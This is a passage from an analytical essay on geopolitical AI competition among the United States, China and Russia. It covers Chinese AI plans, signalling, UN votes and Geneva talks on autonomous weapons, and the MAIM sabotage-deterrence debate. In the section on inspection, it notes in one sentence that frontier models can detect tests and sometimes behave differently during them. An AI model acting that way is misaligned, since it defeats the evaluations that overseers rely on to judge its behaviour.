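Ó hÉigeartaigh's harshest charge is that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this charge but are more cautious themselves, saying only that China is not yet racing in what it says and does publicly.

China's plans focus more on using AI than on developing AGI. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for the country's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to get factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan. The plan's only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths", and the Chinese term for AGI can simply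 mean general-purpose AI.

The Chinese government's actions mostly fit its plans. It has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, which would be odd if it were rushing to build AGI. Chinese developers also give away many of their best models, which a government that wanted sole possession of superintelligence probably would not allow for long.

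Official speeches are less useful as evidence of what China's leaders believe. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to Xinhua, but any leader whose country is behind would prefer cooperation. An article by the scholar Yang Jianlei in the Communist Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* in June is more informative because it was written for a domestic audience. Yang describes AI as a tool of production and not a separate mind, and rejects the Western habit of piling up computing power, but also wants China to go from following to leading.

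The best evidence against Rendall and colleagues comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only the starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post describes Chinese companies as committed to AGI but mostly not to superintelligence, though the writer offers this only as an impression.

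The Chinese state is also treating AI more like a strategic asset. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the industry, and official advice to leading AI specialists not to travel to the United States. As Rendall and colleagues point out, neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but in the month their paper appeared, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

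Chinese interest in superintelligence has also become more visible. VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that China does not worry much about rogue AI wiping out humanity, but the People's Daily had published a dialogue in January on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest such language yet in a Chinese publication of that authority. Leaders who think superintelligence could kill everyone have a reason not to race towards it, but they must also think it is possible, and some may conclude that China should build it before the Americans do.

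The American government has not consistently raced towards AGI either. Officials under Biden worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. But Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Rendall and colleagues add that a government set on winning a race to superintelligence would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The clearest race to AGI is among American companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

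Rendall and colleagues therefore seem right about the Chinese government as it behaves today. But nobody outside the government can tell how much of this behaviour is a choice. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would also praise efficiency, promote practical uses and build up its own chip industry while it waited. A better test will come if Chinese companies can ever make enough advanced chips. If the government then gathered the chips into a few very large data centres under state control, the sceptics would have to change their minds.

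### How the three countries see one another

None of the official assessments of rivals depends on superintelligence. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to become "the world's most influential AI power by 2030", which is close to what China announced in 2017. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and said it had "undermined global strategic stability". Russia called the United States the "main inspirer, organizer and executor" of the West's policy against Russia in its foreign policy concept of March 2023.

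China's leaders also fear what AI could do inside their own country. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system, VandeHei reports. On this view, an American chatbot can be a security threat even if it is far from superintelligent. The fear of falling behind in AI also has older, Chinese roots. *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who said that Xi's phrase, from a July 2026 warning, drew on a familiar Chinese story about the harm of missing earlier technological revolutions.

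Public opinion is hostile but changes quickly.

| Survey | Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 3,605 American adults, March 2025 | Is China a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States? | 42 per cent said enemy in 2024 | 33 per cent |
| Tsinghua University, Chinese adults, 2025 | How favourably do you view the United States, from 1 to 5? | Average of 1.85 in 2024 | Average of 2.38 |
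| Levada Center, about 1,600 Russian adults, May 2025 | Which countries are most hostile to Russia? (up to five answers) | 76 per cent named the United States in 2024 | 40 per cent |

People in Russia and China may hesitate to tell an interviewer what they think, so changes in poll results are more informative than the results themselves. In Russia, the share of people who called the United States hostile fell by almost half in one year. American weapons had hardly changed, but Trump had returned to office and begun talking to Putin. Russians seem to have been responding to politics and to what state television said about it.

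These surveys didn't ask about AI. In April and May 2025, the polling company Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults about it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt that urges the United States to outcompete China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The public evidently doesn't share the haste of some officials, although people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned China.

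### Signals an aggressor would not send

Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe was a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would avoid. Such an act has to be a greater sacrifice for an aggressor than for a peaceful state. An expensive military parade costs both the same, so other states can't use it to tell them apart.

Suppose the American government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China is peaceful. If China is peaceful, the chance that it will agree to a dialogue on AI is 90 per cent, and if it is hostile, 80 per cent. When China agrees, the chance that it is peaceful becomes

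(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 63 per cent

The dialogue has barely changed the estimated chance that China is peaceful. Now suppose that a peaceful China would be 50 per cent likely to dismantle some of its landing ships, and a hostile China only 5 per cent likely. If China dismantles them, the chance that it is peaceful rises to 94 per cent. If it keeps them, the chance falls only to 44 per cent, because a peaceful but nervous state might well have kept them too.

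Software offers few opportunities of this kind. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Western observers could count the Soviet tanks as they left, but a government that deletes a dangerous model can keep a copy, and nobody else can prove that it hasn't. It can also restore a forbidden ability to a model overnight with an update.

Inspection is difficult too. An inspector with full access to a model could steal it, so even an owner with nothing to hide has a good reason to refuse. Full access might not settle the matter anyway, because no one can work out a model's purpose just by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. The inspector would have to test the model, and frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

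Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could signal cooperative intentions by sharing research on how to keep AI under control. They compare this to the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the research is a good idea, but it would be a weak signal of intentions. As they point out, no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a hostile state would have the same reason to share the research.

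Giving away a model's weights is somewhat more revealing, because a developer cannot take them back. Moonshot can no longer deny Kimi K3 to American companies or the Pentagon. But its motive was probably commercial, and Beijing could keep the next model secret. American sales of H200 chips gave China real computing power, and a government determined to keep its rival weak would have avoided that. But the sales also earned money, and some officials hoped they would keep China dependent on American chips. A hostile state could have had reasons to do the same in both cases.

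Hardware is a better source of costly signals. A large data centre is visible from space and takes years to build. A state that put its biggest ones under foreign inspection, or agreed to limit their size, would give up something it could not quickly get back.

### Planning for what a rival could do

Defenders of the race can reasonably reply that governments should plan for what a rival could do rather than what it says it wants, because intentions can change much faster than forces can be built. If China's leaders decided next year to pursue superintelligence, an American government that had relied on their indifference might not have time to respond. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and the other between superpowers. On this view, the competition between states is real whatever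 they call it.

No government consistently bases its defence planning on other states' capabilities rather than their intentions. Britain and France have enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, yet the Pentagon does not prepare for war with them, because it trusts their intentions. American planners worry about Chinese capabilities partly because China claims Taiwan. Planning around capabilities is also hard with AI, because they are nearly as difficult to observe as intentions, and planners who can't see what a rival has tend to prepare for the worst it might have.

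The reply is strongest for ordinary military AI. The PLA has asked suppliers for drone swarms and software to find ships, and Taiwan would need defences against them even if no one in Beijing were interested in superintelligence. The sceptics have no answer to this, and mostly don't attempt one, because they are criticising the race to superintelligence.

Planning for capability gives AI companies a good reason to protect their models from theft, which would make the United States safer whether or not China is racing. It is also a reason to watch for very large data centres in China. But it is a poor reason to skip tests on a model that helps to choose targets, because the model would be just as unreliable if China were ahead.

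### The belief on the five tests

The greatest danger of a mistaken belief in a race is to safety. In his memo, Hegseth invokes an arms race to justify accepting more risk, and companies have invoked China to oppose safety tests. If Chinese leaders are not trying to reach superintelligence first, the Pentagon and the companies are taking some of these risks unnecessarily.

The belief has probably also encouraged military spending. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while suppliers warned of China's progress. But the 2024 figure was only about 0.2 per cent of the whole defence request. The much larger sums the Pentagon now wants for drones are more a response to the war in Ukraine.

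A government could also strike first because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as if it expects this soon. Shared limits on AI are harder to negotiate when each side suspects the other of wanting to win. Even without that suspicion, each would want to verify that the other was complying. Beliefs about an AI race explain almost nothing about the use of force. Russia did not invade Ukraine over superintelligence, and China's claim to Taiwan long predates the commercial AI industry.

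## What limits on military AI each state has accepted

The United States, China and Russia have had several chances since 2023 to agree on limits on military AI, but none has accepted a binding one. They have voted on non-binding UN resolutions and have joined or ignored various political declarations. Governments that deeply distrust each other can still agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear missiles.

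| Proposed limit | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Wrote it | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| REAIM summit declarations (2023, 2024, 2026) | Joined the first two | Joined the first | Joined none |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons (2023) | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons (2025) | Against | Abstained | Against |
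| UN vote on military AI in general (2025) | Against | Probably for | Against |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Against | Not against | Against |
| Statement on human control of nuclear use (2024) | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party |
| Mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (2026) | Opposed | Not among the named opponents | Opposed |
| Understanding on human involvement in major operations (2026) | Agreed | Agreed, according to Washington | Not a party |

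### Declarations outside the United Nations

The American government launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and finished it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, review its legality and keep the ability to switch it off. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final one left this out. The declaration doesn't forbid any weapon, so China and Russia could have endorsed it without giving up any of their drones.

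The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month, and the United States and China both joined a mild "call to action" there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a blueprint that included human control over nuclear weapons. GZERO Media reported that China did not sign and that Russia was not invited. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to human control over nuclear weapons.

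China made such a pledge two months later, on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge's narrower wording may explain why China changed its position. The Seoul blueprint covered every action "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which would include judging whether an attack was under way, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. According to a comparison published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, all three governments stress the value of AI in supporting nuclear command, so a pledge that covers only the final decision restricts them very little.

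At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries backed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Russia has opposed the annual UN resolution on autonomous weapons from the start. In 2023 a General Assembly committee approved the first one by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. By December 2025 the United States had moved to opposing the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six opponents that year: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea. China abstained again.

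The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explains Russia's vote, argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that a group of experts in Geneva is the right forum for discussing them. It opposes "any artificial prohibitions" and says such weapons can make fewer mistakes than human operators. That may be true of a well-tested weapon, but Russia has since tested drones with no radio link on petrol stations in a Ukrainian city.

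A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed in 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia again voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it presumably voted in favour. The resolution's only practical step was a meeting to exchange views, which *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes as lasting three days. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier (Klare, 2025).

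The American delegation objected to the forum. Its *Explanation of vote* warns of "centralized control over a critical technology" and says the Trump administration will reject all UN efforts to control AI. It calls the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and welcomes talks outside the UN with other countries. A three-day meeting seems unlikely to create centralized control over AI, though American officials may have feared that a treaty would follow.

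The third resolution, on AI in nuclear command and control, was new in 2025. In it, the General Assembly demanded that people keep control of these systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China did not vote against it, but the UN summary doesn't name the abstainers, so China may have abstained or voted in favour.

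The American vote looks odd because the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear matters doesn't mention the resolution and refers to a joint statement with the other two. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, begins by endorsing the long-term goal of a world without nuclear weapons and a gradual approach to it. The three may have disliked how the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), tied AI to disarmament. Its first line calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. If so, they could have voted for the resolution and recorded their objection to that line.

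States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control over them. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear powers to guarantee that control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear powers had boycotted the conference.

### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. The parties last agreed to ban a weapon in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block them.

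In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore write rules without deciding whether they would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states thought the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. That month the Dutch government, which chaired the talks, announced that all 128 parties had agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The government did not publish the definition at the time.

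António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for action. In November the parties met in Geneva for a week to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported on the last afternoon that Russia was holding up the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that the talks ended just before five the next morning without overcoming Russia's objections.

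The parties instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, and will then decide whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well as Russia. American delegates preferred voluntary norms, while Russian delegates raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough. A coalition of campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

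The Swiss chairman called the result a "significant step forward", while Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that "Diplomats are very slow." The result is a step forward because the experts will now write an instrument and not just its elements, but it is a small one because Russia or the United States can block that too in 2028.

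Russia had explained its no vote by saying that Geneva was the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, but it then blocked a treaty there. Its real objection is evidently to new restrictions anywhere, as it had also said openly. The United States had explained its no vote by saying it would discuss military AI outside the UN. Three months later it did not join a non-binding declaration made outside the UN, at A Coruña, although it has negotiated directly with China.

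### The American and Chinese agreements of 2026

Late on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement the next day. It described the same two steps but called the technology "artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments expected the dialogue to meet by the end of November.

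*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. At talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which could cover anything from a stolen model to a drone crossing a border. Berkowitz adds that nobody has said what each side would have to tell the other.

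In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once if a nuclear weapon might go off by accident, or if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects. That agreement made it clearer to an officer on duty when to call than the new channel does. For example, an officer who learned today that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers could not tell whether the channel was meant for such an incident.

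China's foreign ministry also said that the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This could be more useful than the AI channel, because the PLA has ignored American calls before, and the armed forces would be the first to deal with a drone that fired by mistake.

The dialogue also has a political limit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This objection, which the United States also raised at the UN, suggests that Washington prefers agreements with one rival at a time.

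Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said only that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

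If a general ordered an attack on a city and sent a hundred drones that chose their own targets there, the attack would break the agreement under Bessent's first version, because a machine would be making military decisions without a person, but not under his last version, because a person launched the operation. He also didn't say what makes an operation "major", or whether someone who watches a screen counts as "involved".

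By early December neither government appeared to have published a text of the Shenzhen understanding or any results from the November dialogue. An oral agreement described by a finance minister is a weak restraint on two armies. If Bessent reported it correctly, though, the understanding extends the 2024 statement from nuclear to conventional weapons. It would rule out, for example, a system that automatically began a counter-attack on another country's fleet.

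Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main unfinished business seems to be tariffs and their trade truce. The summit is unlikely to produce rules on military AI, because the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Russia has no part in the dialogue, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding. But it told the UN in 2025 that it attached great importance to military AI and was interested in "a substantive discussion", and it again pointed to the expert group in Geneva.

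### How far a vote reveals conduct

China's record looks good partly because other states block a treaty. While Russia and the United States oppose one in Geneva, China can support restrictions and please most of the world at almost no risk. Even if both countries dropped their opposition, China could still use the consensus rule to reject the final text. China's support for restrictions would be more convincing if it had lasted through a period when a treaty seemed likely to pass.

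China has also defined the weapons it wants to ban very narrowly. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a paper that year it listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. The Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would not meet this definition, because a person chose the target and the drone did not learn during the flight.

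Russia has used a definition that excludes "ordnance", which arguably exempts any drone that is itself a flying bomb. The Pentagon's definition is much broader and covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States rejects a ban on this wide class of weapons. China supports a ban, but on a class that may contain no weapons at all, so the two countries differ less in how many weapons they are willing to give up than their votes suggest.

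A state can also accept limits that it votes against at the UN. The United States voted against a resolution on human control of nuclear command, but its own policy is to keep people in control. Soviet leaders kept a human crew in Perimeter, their system for automatic retaliation, though no treaty required it. Governments have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, and these probably restrain them more than a UN resolution would.

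For these reasons the votes are weak evidence of whether a state's weapons are safe. They are better evidence on the fourth test, whether a state weakens shared limits, because refusing to join can discourage others. None of the three powers has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave it because they feared an invasion by a neighbour that still used mines. Poland was also one of the seven states that abstained on autonomous weapons that year.

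### Why compliance is hard to check

Cold War agreements mostly limited large objects. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 18 inspections a year to count the other's missiles and warheads until it expired in February 2026. A rule that a person must approve each attack limits a procedure, so inspectors would have much less to count. A drone could comply while its operator confirms each target, but someone could change a setting the next day so that it attacks without confirmation.

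Wreckage offers some evidence, as it did after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, but Russia could easily conceal it by encrypting the next drone's computer or fitting an antenna that nobody uses.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who study arms control, proposed a better method in 2013. An army would keep a record of every attack, showing who approved it and what the operator saw. It would then run each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. If anyone changes even one letter of the record, the code changes too, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the record. The army could therefore give all its codes to an international body without revealing its tactics. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors would ask for its record and check that it produced the same code.

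This would stop an army from inventing an approval months later, but the army could still write a false record on the day or leave an attack out altogether. Inspectors who found a wreck with no matching code would have good reason to suspect an omission. The records also would not show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed a button. The armies would have to agree to keep the records, and the parties to the Geneva talks have not even agreed on whether the rules should be binding.

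Limits on AI in nuclear command are even harder to verify. No government will let a rival study how it would order a nuclear strike, because the rival could learn how to prevent one. The statement of November 2024 therefore depends on trust. This is tolerable because neither leader gains much by breaking the commitment, but for the same reason the statement is little evidence of either leader's willingness to make sacrifices.

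Some useful limits would be easier to verify. A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles would cover Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which is large enough for inspectors to count. The United States has criticised Poseidon at the UN as destabilising. In the same statement, it acknowledged that verification can prevent cheating, but said cost was the reason it had voted against a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament.

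### Who has the worst record

Russia is last or joint last on every row of the table. Some of this is unfair, because the organisers of the first two REAIM summits did not invite it and nobody asked it to join the American and Chinese statements. But leaving those out does not improve its position. It was the only one of the three to vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and it led the resistance in Geneva three years later. Russia's candour is the best thing about its record, since other governments at least know that it does not want new limits.

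Whether the United States or China ranks higher depends on the date and on what is counted. Up to the end of 2024 the United States had the best record. It had written one declaration, joined two others and supported the UN resolutions. Since then it has voted the same way as Russia on all three UN resolutions about AI, and China has the better record at the UN. The United States is still ahead in publishing its own rules, because China has released nothing like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

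The American record has also changed the most. A government that shared the Biden administration's views could go back to voting as that administration did within a year, whereas Russia has held much the same position under the same president throughout.

Russia and the United States both used their influence in Geneva against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule, either could have blocked it alone, so neither is excused by the other's opposition. The other states could write a treaty without them, as they did with landmines, but it would not bind the armies with the most advanced autonomous weapons. The governments most afraid of Russia might also leave it before long.

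## Whether a decisive lead in AI would provoke an attack

No treaty stops the United States, China or Russia from building the most powerful AI it can. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one country to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. If one of the three seemed close to gaining that advantage, the others might use force to stop it. They would have to act before the lead became decisive, and the leading country, knowing this, would have a reason to hurry.

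### How a small lead could grow

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research a hundred times faster than a person. Its owner could run 10,000 copies day and night. Even if the copies sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

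Suppose the leader automates its research in this way six months before its rival does. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it will still be only six months behind. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use those six months to do something permanent, such as disabling the rival's data centres or nuclear weapons.

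Rendall and colleagues think the process may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. But these agents still help human engineers, and nobody knows how quickly that would lead to AI research done without any.

### The older theory of preventive war

Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war with Athens because it feared the growth of Athenian power. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why negotiation may not remove such a fear. A rising state can promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer a war now to a worse position later, even though a lasting bargain would be better for both states. An attack made for this reason is preventive, whereas a state makes a pre-emptive attack to forestall a blow that it expects at any moment.

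A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project could make a rough comparison. Attacking makes sense if

chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead × chance that the attack will stop it × loss from domination > expected cost of the attack

In an invented example, leaders count domination by a rival as a loss of 100. If they see a 20 per cent chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would stop it, attacking reduces their expected loss by 10. That would justify a secret cyberattack with an expected loss of 2. It would not justify missile strikes with a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war that they count as a loss of 300, because the expected loss from the strikes is 30. If the chance of a decisive lead rose to 90 per cent and the chance of stopping it to 80 per cent, an attack would reduce their expected loss by 72, and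 even missile strikes would look worthwhile. The example shows why sabotage is much more likely than bombing.

Governments have seldom been certain enough about a rival's nuclear programme to bomb it. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, but neither state went ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike the United States and China, none of those three countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

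Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that either would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. However, the United States ran that risk in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. That would be harder to see than the missile sites in Cuba, which John F. Kennedy had photographs of, because a photograph can't show that research has sped up.

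China might not want to stop the United States from taking the lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies reach AGI first and then try to make better use of it. China would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

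### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state would not bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

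A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then hack the software or recruit an insider to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. They also want large data centres to be far from cities, and some form of inspection to reassure rivals about what goes on inside.

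Most objections to MAIM start from an important difference between it and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to interrupt research that outsiders can barely see.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify a war, and that no obvious threshold separates acceptable research from a bid for dominance. One of the three restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

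Two other essays also criticised MAIM in April 2025. In one, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, asked what would have to change for MAIM to deter anyone. The other was Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)*, MIRI and other critics worry mainly about unclear red lines, the difficulty of observing progress, and the risk of escalation.

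A red line for automated AI research is hard to draw because automation comes in degrees. A laboratory might let AI do half of its research one year and nine-tenths the next. A rival that treated half as the trigger would be attacking constantly, but if it waited for the last tenth it might be too late. Progress is also easy to conceal if it comes from better methods, because satellites can spot a new power station but not a new training technique that runs on existing chips.

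Sabotage may also do less damage than its advocates hope. A model as large as Kimi K3 fits on a single hard drive, so bombing the data centre would destroy the chips but not necessarily the model. After the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. An AI project might recover similarly, though even a few months' delay could matter to a rival close behind.

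Mueller points out that the leader can't deter sabotage by threatening to do the same in return. A state that is losing might sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to ruin the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something worse, but a threat to start a war over one spoiled training run is hard to believe. The leader also may not know whom to punish.

An ordinary fault can also look like sabotage. While training Llama 3.1, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faults this frequent could make real sabotage hard to detect, but they could also lead a nervous government to blame a rival for innocent breakdowns, especially if both sides had announced that they meant to sabotage each other.

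Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would threaten sabotage even if no one had written about it, because no superpower would accept a rival turning its lead into permanent dominance. They think governments should therefore make the threats more predictable. Supporters also see Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a first step towards inspections and agreed limits. Even vague red lines can deter. NATO never said exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union still had reason to be careful.

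This is a fair reply to critics who think the threats are avoidable, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone from the recommendation that both countries should advance slowly together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. The prediction holds only if China expects such a project to disempower it, is willing to sabotage the project, and frightens the United States into backing down. Even if each condition is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, all three together are only 34 per cent likely.

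Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a prediction of spying and occasional sabotage than as a way to keep the peace. It could also speed up the race, because a leader that expects its rivals to attack before it finishes has a reason to finish sooner and to hide its work. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to avoid this, but a government willing to accept inspectors would already have made the race much less dangerous.

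### The Manhattan trap

The risk of provoking an attack is central to Katzke and Futerman's case against a race to superintelligence. They call the race a trap because the decisive advantage it offers makes it both attractive and dangerous.

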